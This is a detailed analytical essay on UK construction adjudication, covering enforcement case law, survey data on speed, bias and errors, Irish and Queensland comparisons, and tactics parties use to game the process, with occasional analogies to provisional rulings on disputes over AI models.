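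Parties can give an adjudicator authority by their conduct. In *Carillion*, Jackson thought that the Scheme let Owen award interest even if the parties had not put it in dispute. The Court of Appeal disagreed, but let the award stand because Devonport had argued only that it owed nothing and had never challenged Owen's authority to decide about interest.

The other ground is a serious breach of natural justice, the legal term for basic fairness. Each side must have a chance to answer the case against it before an unbiased decision-maker. In *Discain v Opecprime*, the adjudicator discussed the case with one party while excluding the other, and the court refused to enforce his decision. In *Balfour Beatty v Lambeth* (2002), the adjudicator used a method neither side had proposed to work out which delays had held up a building project. He did not let either side comment on the method, and the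 court again refused to enforce the decision.

Judges read both grounds narrowly. Jackson wrote that adjudicators often cannot show the parties their provisional conclusions, which will often fall between the two sides' positions. This is unfair only in exceptional cases like *Balfour Beatty*. It is also not unfair for an adjudicator to disregard evidence that they mistakenly consider irrelevant. Brief reasons are enough, and a losing party who challenges them must show that they were missing or unintelligible and that this caused real harm.

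Losing parties have a strong incentive to look for an exception. Jonathan Cope, an adjudicator, reports in *Adjudication Update* (King, Cope and Churcher, 2026) that parties challenged his jurisdiction in 21 of the 39 cases that did not end early. *Adjudication Update* also describes a 2025 case, *Lapp Industries v 1st Formations*, in which the loser said the adjudicator had gone off on "a frolic of her own". The court accepted that it should step in if an adjudicator decides an important issue on a basis the parties had no chance to address, but found that this had not happened.

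The same year, a court held in *RNJM v Purpose Social Homes* that an adjudicator had no jurisdiction because RNJM had made a false statement about a conflict of interest on the form requesting a nomination. This limit is sensible because the other side had no say in the nomination and had to rely on RNJM to complete the form honestly.

The line between a mistake and a lack of authority is not always clear. Jackson admitted that in borderline cases one judge might see a permissible error where another saw a reason to refuse enforcement. Sir Peter Coulson, a Court of Appeal judge who wrote a leading textbook on adjudication, is one of its strongest supporters, but he has repeated a description of it as a parallel universe where "decisions which everyone knows to be wrong are solemnly upheld by the courts".

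### What the system depends on

Adjudication depends on a contract. Parliament dictates the terms, so one judge called it a "compulsory agreement", but the adjudicator's authority still comes from the parties' agreement and is limited by it. An evaluator who distrusts an AI model usually has no contract with the developer that lets a third person decide their dispute, so legislation or the terms of a licence would have to supply that authority.

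The parties also need a question that fits in a short notice. Owen had four to answer, including whether Carillion had earned a £1.5 million bonus, and he could look for the answers in an agreement both companies had signed. A clear question also makes enforcement easier, because the judge can check whether the adjudicator's decision kept to it.

Mistakes are much easier to correct because most decisions are about money. Jackson said the purpose of adjudication is to decide who should hold the disputed funds until the final result. If the adjudicator is wrong, the other side can later recover the money, usually with interest, provided that the recipient is still solvent. In *Bouygues*, the recipient was in liquidation, so the Court of Appeal stayed enforcement of the payment.

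Adjudicators can also make orders that are not about payment, such as telling a firm to return to a site or to open up finished work for inspection. In *Macob*, Dyson said that an injunction might be appropriate to enforce these orders, but rarely to enforce a simple debt, because someone who disobeys an injunction can be punished for contempt of court. An order to release or withhold an AI model would be similar to the site orders, and a court might want to examine the merits more closely before enforcing it by injunction.

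Finally, the system needs judges who know it well and can act fast. Coulson has called adjudication "the only game in town" for most construction disputes, in a judgment quoted in *2022 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (Nazzini and Kalisz, 2022). He said this was because a specialist must decide within 28 days and a specialist court will enforce the decision within weeks. If the judges had taken Morrison's side in 1999, a main contractor could have ignored the adjudicator's decision, alleged unfairness and kept the money until an arbitrator was free to start.

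## The record of construction adjudication: speed, compliance, error and reversal

Adjudicators in the United Kingdom usually decide within about six weeks, and most disputes seem to end there. Courts seldom refuse to enforce the decisions. Nobody knows how often the decisions are wrong, because the main British studies count court judgments and ask users for their impressions, neither of which can measure mistakes. The best figures come from three surveys by King's College London. Ireland has a similar system and collects data from adjudicators about individual cases, which makes it a useful check on the British figures.

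### Who answered the King's College surveys

King's ran the three surveys with the Adjudication Society, which promotes adjudication and paid part of the cost. Each year the researchers sent one questionnaire to the bodies that nominate adjudicators, mainly asking for numbers, and another to people who take part in adjudications, asking about their experience. In 2022 Nazzini and Kalisz received answers from 10 nominating bodies and 257 individuals. *2023 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (Nazzini and Kalisz, 2023) drew on answers from 9 bodies and 158 individuals, and *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (Nazzini and Godhe, 2024) drew on answers from 10 bodies and 166 individuals.

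The individuals were volunteers. The researchers invited their own contacts, former students, members of two professional societies and anyone who saw the survey on social media. In 2024 about 45% were quantity surveyors, who measure and price building work, 24% were solicitors and 22% were claims consultants. Many of them earn part of their living from adjudication, and subcontractors who had tried it once and hated it were probably less likely to reply.

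The nominating bodies' counts are more reliable. They received 2,264 referrals in the year to April 2024, the most since adjudication became a legal right in 1998 and more than twice the 1,064 in the year to April 2011. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) alone received 1,340. These totals exclude disputes in which the parties chose an adjudicator themselves, and the list of bodies taking part has changed. The growth suggests that claimants find adjudication worth using, but it is weak evidence of whether the decisions are right, since one party can start an adjudication without the other's consent.

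### Speed and cost

The surveys asked how long an adjudication typically took from referral to decision.

| Typical time | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Within 28 days | 16% | 12% | 16% |
| 29 to 42 days | 56% | 60% | 48% |
| More than 42 days | 29% | 28% | 36% |

The 36% in 2024 consists of the 32% of respondents who said 43 to 75 days and the 4% who said longer. Each respondent described a typical case, so we cannot conclude from these figures that 16% of decisions arrived within 28 days. But most users clearly regard the statutory deadline as a minimum. With the seven days allowed between notice and referral, a 42-day adjudication takes 49 days, the same as the median gap between a leading AI laboratory's releases.

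In 2024, 60% of respondents said the length of an adjudication depended mainly on the complexity of the case, and 24% said it depended mainly on the parties' behaviour. One London quantity surveyor thought no adjudicator could meet the 28-day deadline, partly because adjudicators fear that a party refused more time will later accuse them of unfairness. If that is right, the court's power to refuse to enforce unfair decisions slows adjudication even in cases that never reach a court.

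Nazzini and Godhe estimated that an adjudicator works 34 to 47 hours on a typical case, or roughly one working week out of about six. They divided the median total fee in 2024, which was between £12,001 and £14,000, by the median hourly rate, which was between £301 and £350. The parties presumably use most of the remaining time to prepare their arguments and answer each other's.

Limiting what the parties can submit should therefore save more time than finding a faster adjudicator. RICS does this in two simplified procedures. In the first, typically for claims under £100,000, each submission must fit in a single lever arch file and the adjudicator decides within 28 days. The second, for claims under £20,000, has no site visits, a cost cap of £1,000 plus VAT and a brief decision within 14 days. Seven nominating bodies offer such procedures and used them for 425 (19%) of their 2,243 referrals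 in the year to April 2024. A dispute over an AI model would involve far more money, but each submission on a narrow question, such as whether a known jailbreak still works, might fit in one file.

The adjudicator's fee is only part of the cost, because each side also pays its own lawyers and experts. The adjudicator normally cannot order the loser to reimburse the winner for those expenses. The most common claims in 2024 were worth between £125,001 and £500,000, so the adjudicator's fee was usually small compared with the sum in dispute, but it could equal half of a £25,000 claim.

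### Ireland's official figures

Ireland's adjudication law, which applies to building contracts made after 25 July 2016, also sets a 28-day deadline but covers only payment disputes. According to Bernard Gogarty's *Ninth Annual Report of the Chairperson of the Construction Contracts Adjudication Panel*, he received 85 applications and appointed 79 adjudicators in the year to 25 July 2025. Adjudicators also sent the government information on 59 cases, including some that the parties may have arranged without him.

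| What happened in the 59 Irish cases | Cases |
|---|---:|
| Adjudicator issued a decision | 37 |
| Parties settled | 8 |
| Referring party withdrew | 7 |
| Adjudicator resigned | 6 |
| Adjudicator had no jurisdiction | 1 |

Of the 37 Irish decisions, 13 came within 28 days, 16 more within 42 days, and 8 took longer. So 78% arrived within six weeks, while 64% of the British respondents in 2024 said that six weeks or less was typical. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the Irish figure is a share of decisions and the British figure is a share of respondents, and because British adjudicators also hear disputes that are not about payment. But the Irish data support the general impression from the surveys that six weeks is normal and four weeks is quick.

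The party that started the Irish case won outright in 26 of the 37 decisions and partly won in another 7. Over five years it won outright in 59% of 232 decisions, the other side won 18%, and the rest were split. This isn't good evidence of bias, since the referring party can choose a strong case and leave a weak one alone. The results also vary a lot from year to year: outright wins rose from 50% to 70% between the last two annual reports. (Gogarty's conclusion describes the 33 full and partial wins as a 70% success rate, but 33 out of 37 is 89%. The 70% is for outright wins.)

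Adjudicators supply the Irish information themselves, and Gogarty cannot be sure that it covers every case. Those who finish on time may be more willing to report. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Chair of building-disputes body re-appointed*, his appointments since 2022 cover 342 disputes worth €178 million, an average of about €520,000 each.

### Suspected bias

In 2022, 40% of the respondents who were not mainly adjudicators said they had suspected an adjudicator of bias at least once. Sir Peter Coulson called this "truly startling" in his foreword to the study. The 2023 survey asked only about the previous year, and 27% said they had suspected bias in that time. In both years the most common reason was the adjudicator's relationship with a party or its representatives.

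Renato Nazzini, who led the research, thinks these suspicions are probably mistaken, because courts have very rarely found an adjudicator biased. This is only mildly reassuring, because a party can't prove bias unless it finds out about the connection, and in 2022, 45% of respondents said adjudicators rarely or never volunteered information that might make them look biased.

However, the 40% is a share of respondents, many of whom had taken part in dozens of adjudications. Someone who suspected bias in one case out of 100 counts the same as someone who suspected it every time, so the share of cases in which anyone suspected bias must be much lower. In the same survey, 78% said adjudicators treated the two sides equally always or most of the time.

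The nominating bodies with a complaints procedure received only 12 formal complaints in the year to April 2024, compared with 2,226 referrals. They upheld one and had not yet decided another.

Suspicion of this kind would probably be worse in AI disputes. Few people can judge whether a frontier model's safeguards work, and many of them have worked for one of the leading laboratories or would like to. A compulsory declaration of interests, which 88% of respondents wanted in 2023, would be an easy first step.

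### Challenge, refusal, reversal and error

Claims about how well adjudication works often confuse challenges, refusals of enforcement, reversals and errors. A challenge is any attempt by a party to resist the adjudicator's authority or decision, whether during the adjudication or later in court. Refusals of enforcement usually concern the adjudicator's authority or fairness, and reversals usually concern the merits. An error is a wrong answer on the facts or the law, whether or not anyone proves it.

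Errors, challenges and refusals to enforce need not occur together. In *Bouygues*, the adjudicator made an error and the decision was challenged, but the court enforced it. Carillion lost its earlier decision against Devonport over jurisdiction, which isn't evidence either way about whether the adjudicator's figures were right.

### How many disputes go further

In 2024, 52% of respondents said that none of their adjudicated disputes had gone on to court or arbitration in the past year. Another 18% put the share below 5%, and 13% did not know. Nazzini and Godhe take this as evidence that parties mostly comply with adjudicators' decisions.

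The 52% is weaker evidence than it looks, because about half the respondents had taken part in only one to five adjudications that year. If one dispute in five went further, and the cases were independent, someone with three cases would have a 51% chance of seeing none go further (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Some of the disputes were recent, and the losing side may have sued after the survey closed.

The 2022 survey avoids most of this problem because it asked about respondents' whole careers. A quarter had never seen an adjudicated dispute go further, and another 42% put the share that did below 5%. Together they make up two-thirds of respondents, many with long experience, so probably only a small minority of disputes continue.

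That still does not show how many losers paid what the adjudicator ordered. A winner that needs cash may accept 70% of the award to avoid a court case, and one whose opponent has gone bankrupt may give up. The question also combined cases in which a winner sues to collect the money with cases in which a loser sues to get it back.

### What the 77% is a share of

To study enforcement, the King's researchers used court judgments rather than opinions. They looked for every reported judgment of the Technology and Construction Court since 1 October 2011 on a claim to enforce an adjudicator's decision, and by the 2024 study they had found 219. According to the same nominating-body statistics, there were 22,160 referrals from May 2011 to April 2024, a period that starts five months before the one used for the judgments.

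| Result | Judgments | Share of the 219 judgments | Share of the 22,160 referrals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Enforced in full | 169 | 77% | 0.76% |
| Enforced in part | 7 | 3% | 0.03% |
| Refused in full | 43 | 20% | 0.19% |

So the court refused to enforce at least part of the decision in 50 cases, or 23% of the reported judgments. That rate can't be applied to all adjudicators' decisions, because the cases that reach judgment include an unusually large share in which the loser had something worth arguing. If the loser pays, there is no enforcement claim. If it refuses but has a hopeless defence, its lawyers will often tell it to settle before a judge rules.

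Losing parties argued lack of jurisdiction in 128 of the 219 cases and succeeded in 32, a quarter of them. They argued breach of natural justice in 72 and succeeded in 20. Both arguments succeeded in 10 cases. Other grounds, including fraud, the winner's insolvency and separate applications asking the court to decide a point of law, contributed to 16 refusals. A few of the refusals may therefore reflect real errors by the adjudicator.

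The split between full and partial refusals is less certain than the total. In 2022 Nazzini and Kalisz counted 30 full and 10 partial refusals among 189 judgments. The count two years later had only 7 partial refusals, even though it also starts in October 2011 and should include all the earlier cases, so the researchers must have reclassified some of them.

Irish courts have refused enforcement even less often. According to Philip Lee's *Construction Contracts Statutory Adjudication*, the High Court first did so in 2025, in two cases. In one, the referring party had not delivered its notice in the way the contract required. In the other, the employer had claimed a payment for wrongful termination that its contract did not provide for. The two refusals are fewer than 1% of the 232 decisions Irish adjudicators reported over five years, and neither depended on whether the adjudicator's sums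 were correct.

### Why 0.23% is not an error rate

In 2023 Nazzini and Kalisz divided 43 refusals by 19,896 referrals and concluded that courts had defeated adjudicators' decisions in only 0.22% of cases. They warned that the number of decisions might differ from the number of referrals. With the 2024 figures, the same calculation gives 50 ÷ 22,160, or 0.23%. This rate, about one in 440, does not measure how often adjudicators go wrong.

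Many referrals never produce a decision. In Ireland, 37 of 59 cases (63%) did. If the same proportion held in Britain, the 22,160 referrals would have led to about 13,900 decisions, and the refusal rate would be 0.36%. The true number of decisions could be lower, or it could be higher because some adjudications never pass through a nominating body.

The count of 50 refusals is also incomplete. The Technology and Construction Court sends many small enforcement claims to the county court in London. It transferred 58 in the year to September 2023, more than three times the average of about 17 a year for the 219 reported judgments. The count also leaves out Scottish cases, which Scottish courts handle, and some judgments in England that go unreported.

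Many more disputes settle before judgment, so no court decides whether the adjudicator was right. About 81% of cases in the Technology and Construction Court settled before judgment in the year to September 2023. *Technology and Construction Court Annual Report 2024-2025 Takeaways* (Vernon, Rhodes and Benz, 2026) gives a figure of around 85% for two years later. Both figures cover every kind of claim the court hears, and enforcement claims may settle more or less often.

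Cost keeps other cases out of court. Suppose an adjudicator wrongly orders a firm to pay £40,000, and the firm thinks it has a 60% chance of getting the money back at trial. On average it stands to recover £24,000, which a trial could easily use up. The sensible course is to pay and not sue, so the error never appears in any statistics.

Even complete enforcement records would not measure how accurate adjudicators are, because judges enforcing a decision usually don't ask whether it is right. All 169 decisions that the court enforced in full could contain errors of the kind in *Bouygues*, and most of the 43 that it refused in full could have been correct on the merits. A low refusal rate is good evidence that adjudicators generally stay within their authority and give both sides a hearing, and that courts support the system. To measure accuracy, someone would have to review the disputes themselves.

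### What is known about reversals and errors

None of the three King's studies counts reversals. The researchers did not have anyone decide a sample of cases again, and they did not compare adjudicators' decisions with later judgments and arbitration awards in the same disputes.

Some decisions are later reversed. In the 2023 survey, a quantity surveyor from the Midlands described a court overturning an adjudicator's decision after seeing documents that should have been in the adjudication. The short timetable makes it easier for a party to leave a document out. In a dispute over an AI model, the developer would hold most of the test results, usage records and details of the filters. The decision-maker would need an adjudicator's power to demand them, and enough technical knowledge to know what to ask for.

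A count of reversals would still be a poor guide to errors. Losers reopen the cases they expect to win, so the reversal rate in those cases would probably be higher than the error rate in all cases. Some errors would also go uncounted, because a loser has little reason to sue a winner that can't repay, and more than 4,000 British construction companies became insolvent in the year before the 2023 study. A later decision can also change the sum owed without showing that the earlier one was wrong. For example, a contractor may first win because the other side missed a notice deadline, a type of claim that 63% of respondents in 2024 listed among the most common.

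The 2022 survey comes closest to estimating errors. It asked how often adjudicators made clear errors that changed the outcome, excluding slips in typing or copying.

| Share of decisions with such an error | Respondents |
|---|---:|
| None seen | 15% |
| 1–10% | 38% |
| 11–30% | 27% |
| 31–50% | 9% |
| 51–70% | 6% |
| More than 70% | 6% |

The median respondent chose the 1–10% range. The mean, using the midpoint of each range, is about 20% because a minority gave very high answers. Both are far above 0.23%, but they measure opinions about errors, not actual error rates. People who lose a case tend to think the decision was clearly wrong, and their lawyers may encourage them. Nazzini and Kalisz also point out that people might say the same about courts and arbitrators. A judge with a year presumably does better than an adjudicator with a week, but the survey doesn't measure how much better.

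Researchers could get a more useful figure by giving the same case file to two adjudicators who do not know each other's answer. If each dispute has one right result, at least one adjudicator is wrong whenever the two disagree, so disagreement in 20% of cases would mean an average error rate of at least 10%. The rate could be higher, since both might make the same mistake or lack the same document. At the median fee of about £13,000, a second decision in 100 cases would cost about £1.3 million.

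Confidentiality is a larger obstacle than cost. British adjudicators' decisions are private, and in 2023, 52% of respondents wanted them to stay private, although 55% would have accepted a pilot that published redacted decisions. Queensland, in Australia, already publishes its decisions in full, so outsiders can at least read the reasoning. A law creating provisional rulings on AI models could require independent experts to decide a sample of disputes afresh. That requirement would be much harder to add once developers were used to secrecy.

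## How parties game construction adjudication

The party that starts a construction adjudication decides when it begins and what questions the adjudicator must answer, and can often influence who the adjudicator is. Most of the tactics that worry British practitioners exploit one of these powers. *The future of construction adjudication*, by the law firm Kennedys, reports that 22% of respondents to the 2022 King's College survey said parties abused the procedure always or most of the time, and another 59% said they sometimes did. The main tactic of responding parties is to object to the adjudicator's authority.

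### Missed notices and "smash and grab" claims

During a building project, the contractor regularly applies for payment for the work done so far. A client that disagrees with the amount can give its own figure in a payment notice, which has a deadline. If it misses that deadline, it can still dispute the amount in a "pay less" notice. If it misses both, it must pay the sum in the contractor's application, whatever the work was worth. A contractor that spots the mistake can ask an adjudicator to order payment of the whole sum. The industry calls this a smash-and-grab claim.

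Suppose a contractor applies on 1 June for £500,000 for work the client values at £200,000. Under a common standard contract, the client has until 6 June to send a payment notice and until 19 June to send a pay less notice, and must pay by 22 June. The client misses both deadlines and sends its figures on 20 June. The contractor has to prove only the dates, and the adjudicator orders the client to pay £500,000 without considering what the work was worth.

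The amounts in real cases can be much larger.

| Case | Contractor's application | Lower valuation | Who made the lower valuation |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| *ISG v Seevic* (2014) | £1,097,696 | £615,450 | A second adjudicator |
| *Galliford Try v Estura* (2015) | £3.9 million | £1.14 million | The client |
| *S&T v Grove* (2018) | £14,009,906 | £1,407,748 | The client |

In *ISG*, a High Court judge held that a client that sends no notice has in effect agreed to the contractor's figure. The client therefore could not start a second adjudication about the value of the same work, and normally had to wait for a later payment to correct the mistake. In *Galliford Try*, the same judge was uneasy about this result because there might be no later payment large enough to do so. He made the client pay £1.5 million at once and suspended the rest.

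The Court of Appeal changed this in *S&T (UK) Ltd v Grove Developments Ltd* (2018). S&T had built a hotel at Heathrow for Grove, which missed the deadline for its payment notice but sent a pay less notice on the last permitted day. The notice referred to a calculation Grove had emailed five days earlier, without repeating it. An adjudicator thought this made the notice invalid and ordered Grove to pay the full £14 million. The courts disagreed, so Grove did not have to pay.

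That was enough to decide the case, but High Court judges had contradicted one another about second adjudications, and the parties asked the appeal judges to settle the point. Sir Rupert Jackson, who had also decided *Carillion*, held that a client that misses both notices can still ask an adjudicator to decide the true value of the work, but only after paying the contractor's figure. He reasoned that a client may have as little as 10 days to prepare a pay less notice, which is too short for a definitive valuation, so missing the deadline should determine only who holds the money for now.

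In the June example, the client would pay £500,000 and start a second adjudication to recover £300,000. If that took seven weeks, the contractor would gain only about £3,200 in interest at 8% a year. But the client would have to pay lawyers, and perhaps an adjudicator's fee of about £13,000, and it might lose most of the £300,000 if the contractor went bankrupt first. So the client might reasonably settle for less than it was owed.

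Jackson acknowledged the danger of bankruptcy but said a client worried about it should take care to send its notices on time. That is fair to expect of a hotel developer, but harsher on a small firm that builds once a decade. In an earlier case, the chemical company ICI had paid about £8.3 million on two such claims, and the contractor later went into liquidation. A judge held that ICI was entitled to recover any overpayment, though that right may be worth little against a company in liquidation.

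The law firm HFW expected the *Grove* ruling to remove the strategic benefit of smash-and-grab claims. Sears and James, in *Smash and grab raiders sentenced*, recall that when the High Court decided the case earlier in 2018, commentators thought it might end such claims. In the 2024 survey by Nazzini and Godhe, however, 63% of respondents still named them among the most common claims, compared with 38% for disputes about the true value of a final account and 35% for disputes about the true value of an interim payment. Respondents could choose several answers, so this does not mean that 63% of all claims were of this kind, as one of the survey's own forewords says.

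Contractors still have good reasons to bring these claims. The claims cost little to prove and produce money quickly, and a client cannot avoid them by rushing to get a valuation. In *Henry v Alu-Fix* (2023), a client tried to start a true-value adjudication while the parties were still disputing its notice. The court held that the second adjudicator had no authority because the client had not yet paid.

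The notice rules are also easy to get wrong. King and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which a firm sent a payment notice five days late but nine days before the deadline for a pay less notice. The firm argued that the document should count as a pay less notice, since the other side knew the figure in time. The court rejected this argument because the document was, on its face, a payment notice.

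Some would not call this gaming, because the client has two chances to send a simple document, and a contractor that has already paid for labour and materials has a legitimate interest in a firm deadline. The tactic becomes abusive when the contractor inflates its application, hoping that nobody will answer it. The survey cannot show how often that happens.

### Long preparation, short replies

A party can prepare its case for months before giving notice of adjudication, while its opponent typically has 7 to 14 days to respond. Some referring parties add to the pressure by sending large numbers of irrelevant documents, according to Kennedys. Others leave their main arguments out of the referral and save them for the reply, or start the adjudication just before the August or Christmas holidays.

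The High Court's judgment in *Eurocom Ltd v Siemens Plc* (2014) describes one such adjudication over Christmas. Eurocom had installed communications systems at two London Underground stations for Siemens. In October 2013 it sent Siemens a claim with 16 files of documents, and a month later it started an adjudication. Siemens had to respond by 5 December, 13 days after it received the referral by email. On the morning of 24 December, Eurocom delivered its final submission with six more files. Siemens was closing that afternoon until 6 January and asked for an extension to 20 January. The adjudicator gave it until 5 p.m. on 3 January.

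Siemens had received the claim a month before the adjudication began, so it was not taken entirely by surprise. It also got further chances to comment, and with extensions the case lasted until 28 January. But extensions need the referring party's consent, so a responding party that needs more time may depend on the opponent that put it under time pressure.

Holiday ambushes may be less common than people think. The nominating bodies received 124 referrals in December 2023, the fewest of any month that year and about a third below the monthly average, and Nazzini and Godhe suggest that the Christmas ambush may be unpopular. But a party that wants its opponent to work over Christmas would start in November, as Eurocom did, and November 2023 was the third-busiest month of the year, with 207 referrals.

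British law offers little protection against parties who abuse adjudication. An adjudicator who thinks a party is abusing the process can decline the appointment, resign, or make that party pay the adjudicator's fees. The law firm Kennedys thinks the fees are probably too small to deter anyone. Queensland gives the parties more time in large claims.

### Influencing who decides

Eurocom's adjudication also became the leading case on manipulating the appointment of an adjudicator. The RICS application form asked whether any adjudicators would have a conflict of interest. Peter Giles, a consultant acting for Eurocom, listed 13 people and anyone connected with a certain law firm. One of the 13 was Matthew Molloy, who had found in an earlier adjudication that Eurocom owed Siemens about £35,000.

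RICS normally appoints the same adjudicator for later disputes under a contract, to save time and money. This time it chose someone else, who awarded Eurocom £1.6 million including interest. Giles later told the court that he largely used the conflict box as "a pre-emptive rejection list".

Mr Justice Ramsey found a very strong preliminary case that Giles had deliberately or recklessly made a false statement. Such a fraudulent statement would void the appointment whether or not RICS believed it, so he refused to enforce the £1.6 million decision. He also ordered Eurocom to pay costs on the indemnity basis, which is more generous than usual to the party receiving them (Keating Chambers, *Eurocom Limited v Siemens Plc*, 2014).

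RICS could probably have prevented this by sending Siemens a copy of the form, as its guidance said it would. It did not, and when Siemens asked for a copy in November, RICS refused and supplied one only in January. Ramsey thought Siemens would probably have corrected the false statement if it had seen the form, but he held that RICS had no legal duty to send it.

After the case, RICS added a warning about false statements to its form, according to Mills & Reeve. But under a 2011 Court of Appeal decision, a party that dislikes the person nominated can lawfully let its notice lapse and apply again. Giles said his list was meant to save the time and money this takes.

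The next successful challenge of this kind came 11 years later, according to CMS's *Misrepresentations on nomination form invalidate adjudication*. An adjudicator named Bunker had ruled against the builder RNJM in two adjudications in 2024, and RNJM had not paid his fees. Its opponent, Purpose Social Homes, was also liable for the fees and paid them. Two days later RNJM applied for another adjudicator and told RICS that Bunker had a conflict because of a "dispute over payment". The new adjudicator awarded RNJM £132,884.72.

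In the High Court's *RNJM Limited v Purpose Social Homes Limited* (2025), Judge Kelly refused to enforce this award without a trial. RNJM had never explained what the dispute with Bunker was, and Purpose had a realistic prospect of proving that the statement was false. She gave judgment more than eight months after the adjudicator's decision, so even a clumsy attempt to avoid an adjudicator can take months to undo. A more careful applicant may succeed. In a 2024 case, a party wrote only of a "potential" conflict and said that an appointment would be "inappropriate", and the court did not treat this as a reason to refuse enforcement.

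### Queensland's central registry

In Queensland, claimants used to choose which private company would appoint the adjudicator. These companies, called authorised nominating authorities, competed for applications, which gave them a reason to appoint adjudicators whom claimants liked.

In December 2012, the state government asked a barrister, Andrew Wallace, to review the system. He reported in May 2013, according to a Queensland Parliament paper. The responsible minister, Mander (2014), told parliament that the consultation had produced "example after example" of perceived bias. He quoted a lawyer's complaint that the system encouraged "ANA shopping" (choosing a favourable nominating authority) and "adjudicator shopping". The government moved appointments to a registrar in the Queensland Building and Construction Commission, a public body. Other Australian states kept the private authorities,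 according to Resolution Institute's *Building and construction payment disputes*.

The evidence Mander cited concerned how users saw the system, and some of them had presumably lost cases. It does not establish that claimants won more often with some nominating companies than with others. But the conflict of interest was clear from how the system worked, and a government does not need proof of biased decisions to remove it.

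Nominating bodies in the United Kingdom remain largely unregulated, and a claimant can often choose among them if the contract does not name one. Renato Nazzini says the market has produced reputable bodies without government intervention. One of them, UK Adjudicators, charges no nomination fee, and its panel grew from 22 members in 2018 to 249 in 2024. This competition keeps costs down, but it gives the bodies some of the same incentives that raised concern in Queensland.

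### Objections to jurisdiction

A responding party has little to lose by arguing that the adjudicator lacks authority. If the adjudicator agrees, the case ends or shrinks. If not, the party can raise the objection again when the winner asks a court to enforce the decision. A party that stays silent may lose the right to object, as Devonport did in *Carillion* on the question of interest.

King and colleagues report how the adjudicator Jonathan Cope ruled in the 21 cases in which parties challenged his jurisdiction. In the table, objections to the whole case include claims that no dispute existed yet or that someone had already decided the dispute.

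| Cope's ruling | Objections to the whole case | Objections to part of it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accepted | 3 | 3 |
| Partly accepted | 1 | 3 |
| Rejected | 9 | 2 |

Ten of the 21 objections succeeded at least partly, so routine objections are not just time-wasting. Some kept the other side from gaming the process, for example when a referring party tried to enlarge the dispute in its reply. In the reported court enforcement cases, a quarter of jurisdiction arguments succeeded. Cope's figures cover one adjudicator's work, including a few Irish cases, and other adjudicators may be stricter.

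Objections can still slow a case down. One simplified procedure for claims up to £100,000 lets adjudicators treat a dispute as unsuitable if they cannot deal with the jurisdictional objections within two hours. A responding party that wants to avoid the cheaper procedure therefore has a reason to complicate its objections.

### Repeated referrals

A party can normally refer only one dispute at a time. It can get round the ban on deciding the same dispute twice by dividing a disagreement into separate questions. S&T brought three adjudications against Grove in 2017, over which terms were in the contract, how much extra time S&T should have had, and whether the pay less notice was valid. None of them covered the value of the work.

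RNJM brought five adjudications in 2024, all over a block of six flats in Harrogate. It let the first collapse by failing to provide security for the adjudicator's fees, after Purpose, the responding party, had served its defence. Three days after the adjudicator resigned, RNJM referred the same dispute again, now knowing what Purpose would argue. It won that adjudication, then lost two smash-and-grab claims, starting the second of these almost as soon as it had lost the first.

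The surveys do not measure how common this is. Each referral costs the other side legal fees that it normally cannot recover even if it wins. Judge Kelly noted that failing to pay for earlier adjudications as ordered is an example of "unreasonable and oppressive behaviour", but by then Purpose had defended all five. Appointing the same adjudicator each time probably helps, because that person will recognise an old argument. This is another reason to stop parties from excluding an adjudicator who has ruled against them.

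In *Bellway v Surgo* (2024), the court allowed a party to use a single adjudication to claim the full sum in its application and, if that failed, the true value of the work. This also reduces the need for multiple referrals.

### Claims by insolvent companies

Insolvent companies can start adjudications too, despite the risk seen in *Bouygues* that they could not repay the money. Bresco, an electrical contractor, worked for another firm, Lonsdale, on a London building before going into liquidation. In 2018 its liquidators tried to refer a £219,000 claim to an adjudicator, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2020). Lonsdale said Bresco owed it over £300,000, as summarised in the UK Supreme Court's *Bresco Electrical Services Ltd (in liquidation) (Appellant) v Michael J Lonsdale (Electrical)*. If both were right, Bresco owed Lonsdale at least £81,000 overall.

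According to Gowling WLG's *The Supreme Court decision in Bresco v Lonsdale [2020]*, the Court of Appeal accepted that the adjudicator had authority but stopped the adjudication as "an exercise in futility", because no court would enforce the result. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Fenwick Elliott's *Bresco Electrical Services Ltd (In Liquidation) v Lonsdale (Electrical) Ltd* reports Lord Briggs's point that most adjudications resolve the underlying dispute for good, so a decision can be useful even if no court enforces it.

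Courts now protect the other side at the enforcement stage. Since a further Court of Appeal case in 2021, a court will quickly enforce an insolvent company's award only if the other side's claim has no substance, or if nobody disputes that claim and the award is reduced to the balance. The company must also provide clear security for repayment. In Nazzini and Godhe's 2024 survey, 18% of respondents said that in the past year they had taken part in an adjudication started by an insolvent party, but only 1% had taken part in an insolvent party's attempt to enforce a decision. Liquidators may mostly be using adjudication to reach a settlement, or giving up when they cannot provide security.

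A client could also withhold payment until its contractor was nearly bankrupt, then argue that the contractor was too weak financially to be trusted with the money. Judges therefore usually refuse to suspend payment if the client's failure to pay caused a significant part of the contractor's difficulties, or if the contractor was in much the same financial position when the client hired it.

### Who gains from a short clock

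A party gains more from choosing the timing, the question or the adjudicator when the procedure is short. In a two-year lawsuit, the opponent of a party that prepared for three months can overcome that head start. With 14 days to respond, the opponent has less than a sixth of the time to prepare. A narrow question or a sympathetic adjudicator also matters more when the decision takes effect within weeks and the parties often treat it as final.

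Removing a choice that parties can abuse looks more promising than punishing the abuse. A central registrar can prevent a claimant from selecting a friendly nominating body without anyone having to prove dishonesty. The *Eurocom* rule, which requires such proof, has defeated only two awards in 11 years. The *Grove* rule leaves the contractor's choice in place but makes the gain temporary, and contractors evidently still think the gain is worth having.

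The choice of when to start is harder to take away, because Parliament gave it to claimants on purpose. In 1996 the typical claimant was a subcontractor that had paid its workers and could not afford to wait, but the law gives the same advantage to a contractor claiming £14 million for a hotel.

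## Technically complex disputes: Queensland, Singapore and standing dispute boards

A short deadline can work for a hard technical dispute, usually because someone extends the deadline or narrows the question. British parties often agree to extra time. Queensland law gives large claims a longer timetable, Singapore lets a second adjudicator quickly review the first one's decision, and many large international projects appoint a board of experts before any dispute begins. The evidence on how long each of these takes is much better than the evidence on how accurate the results are.

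### Twenty-year-old fire defects in Basingstoke

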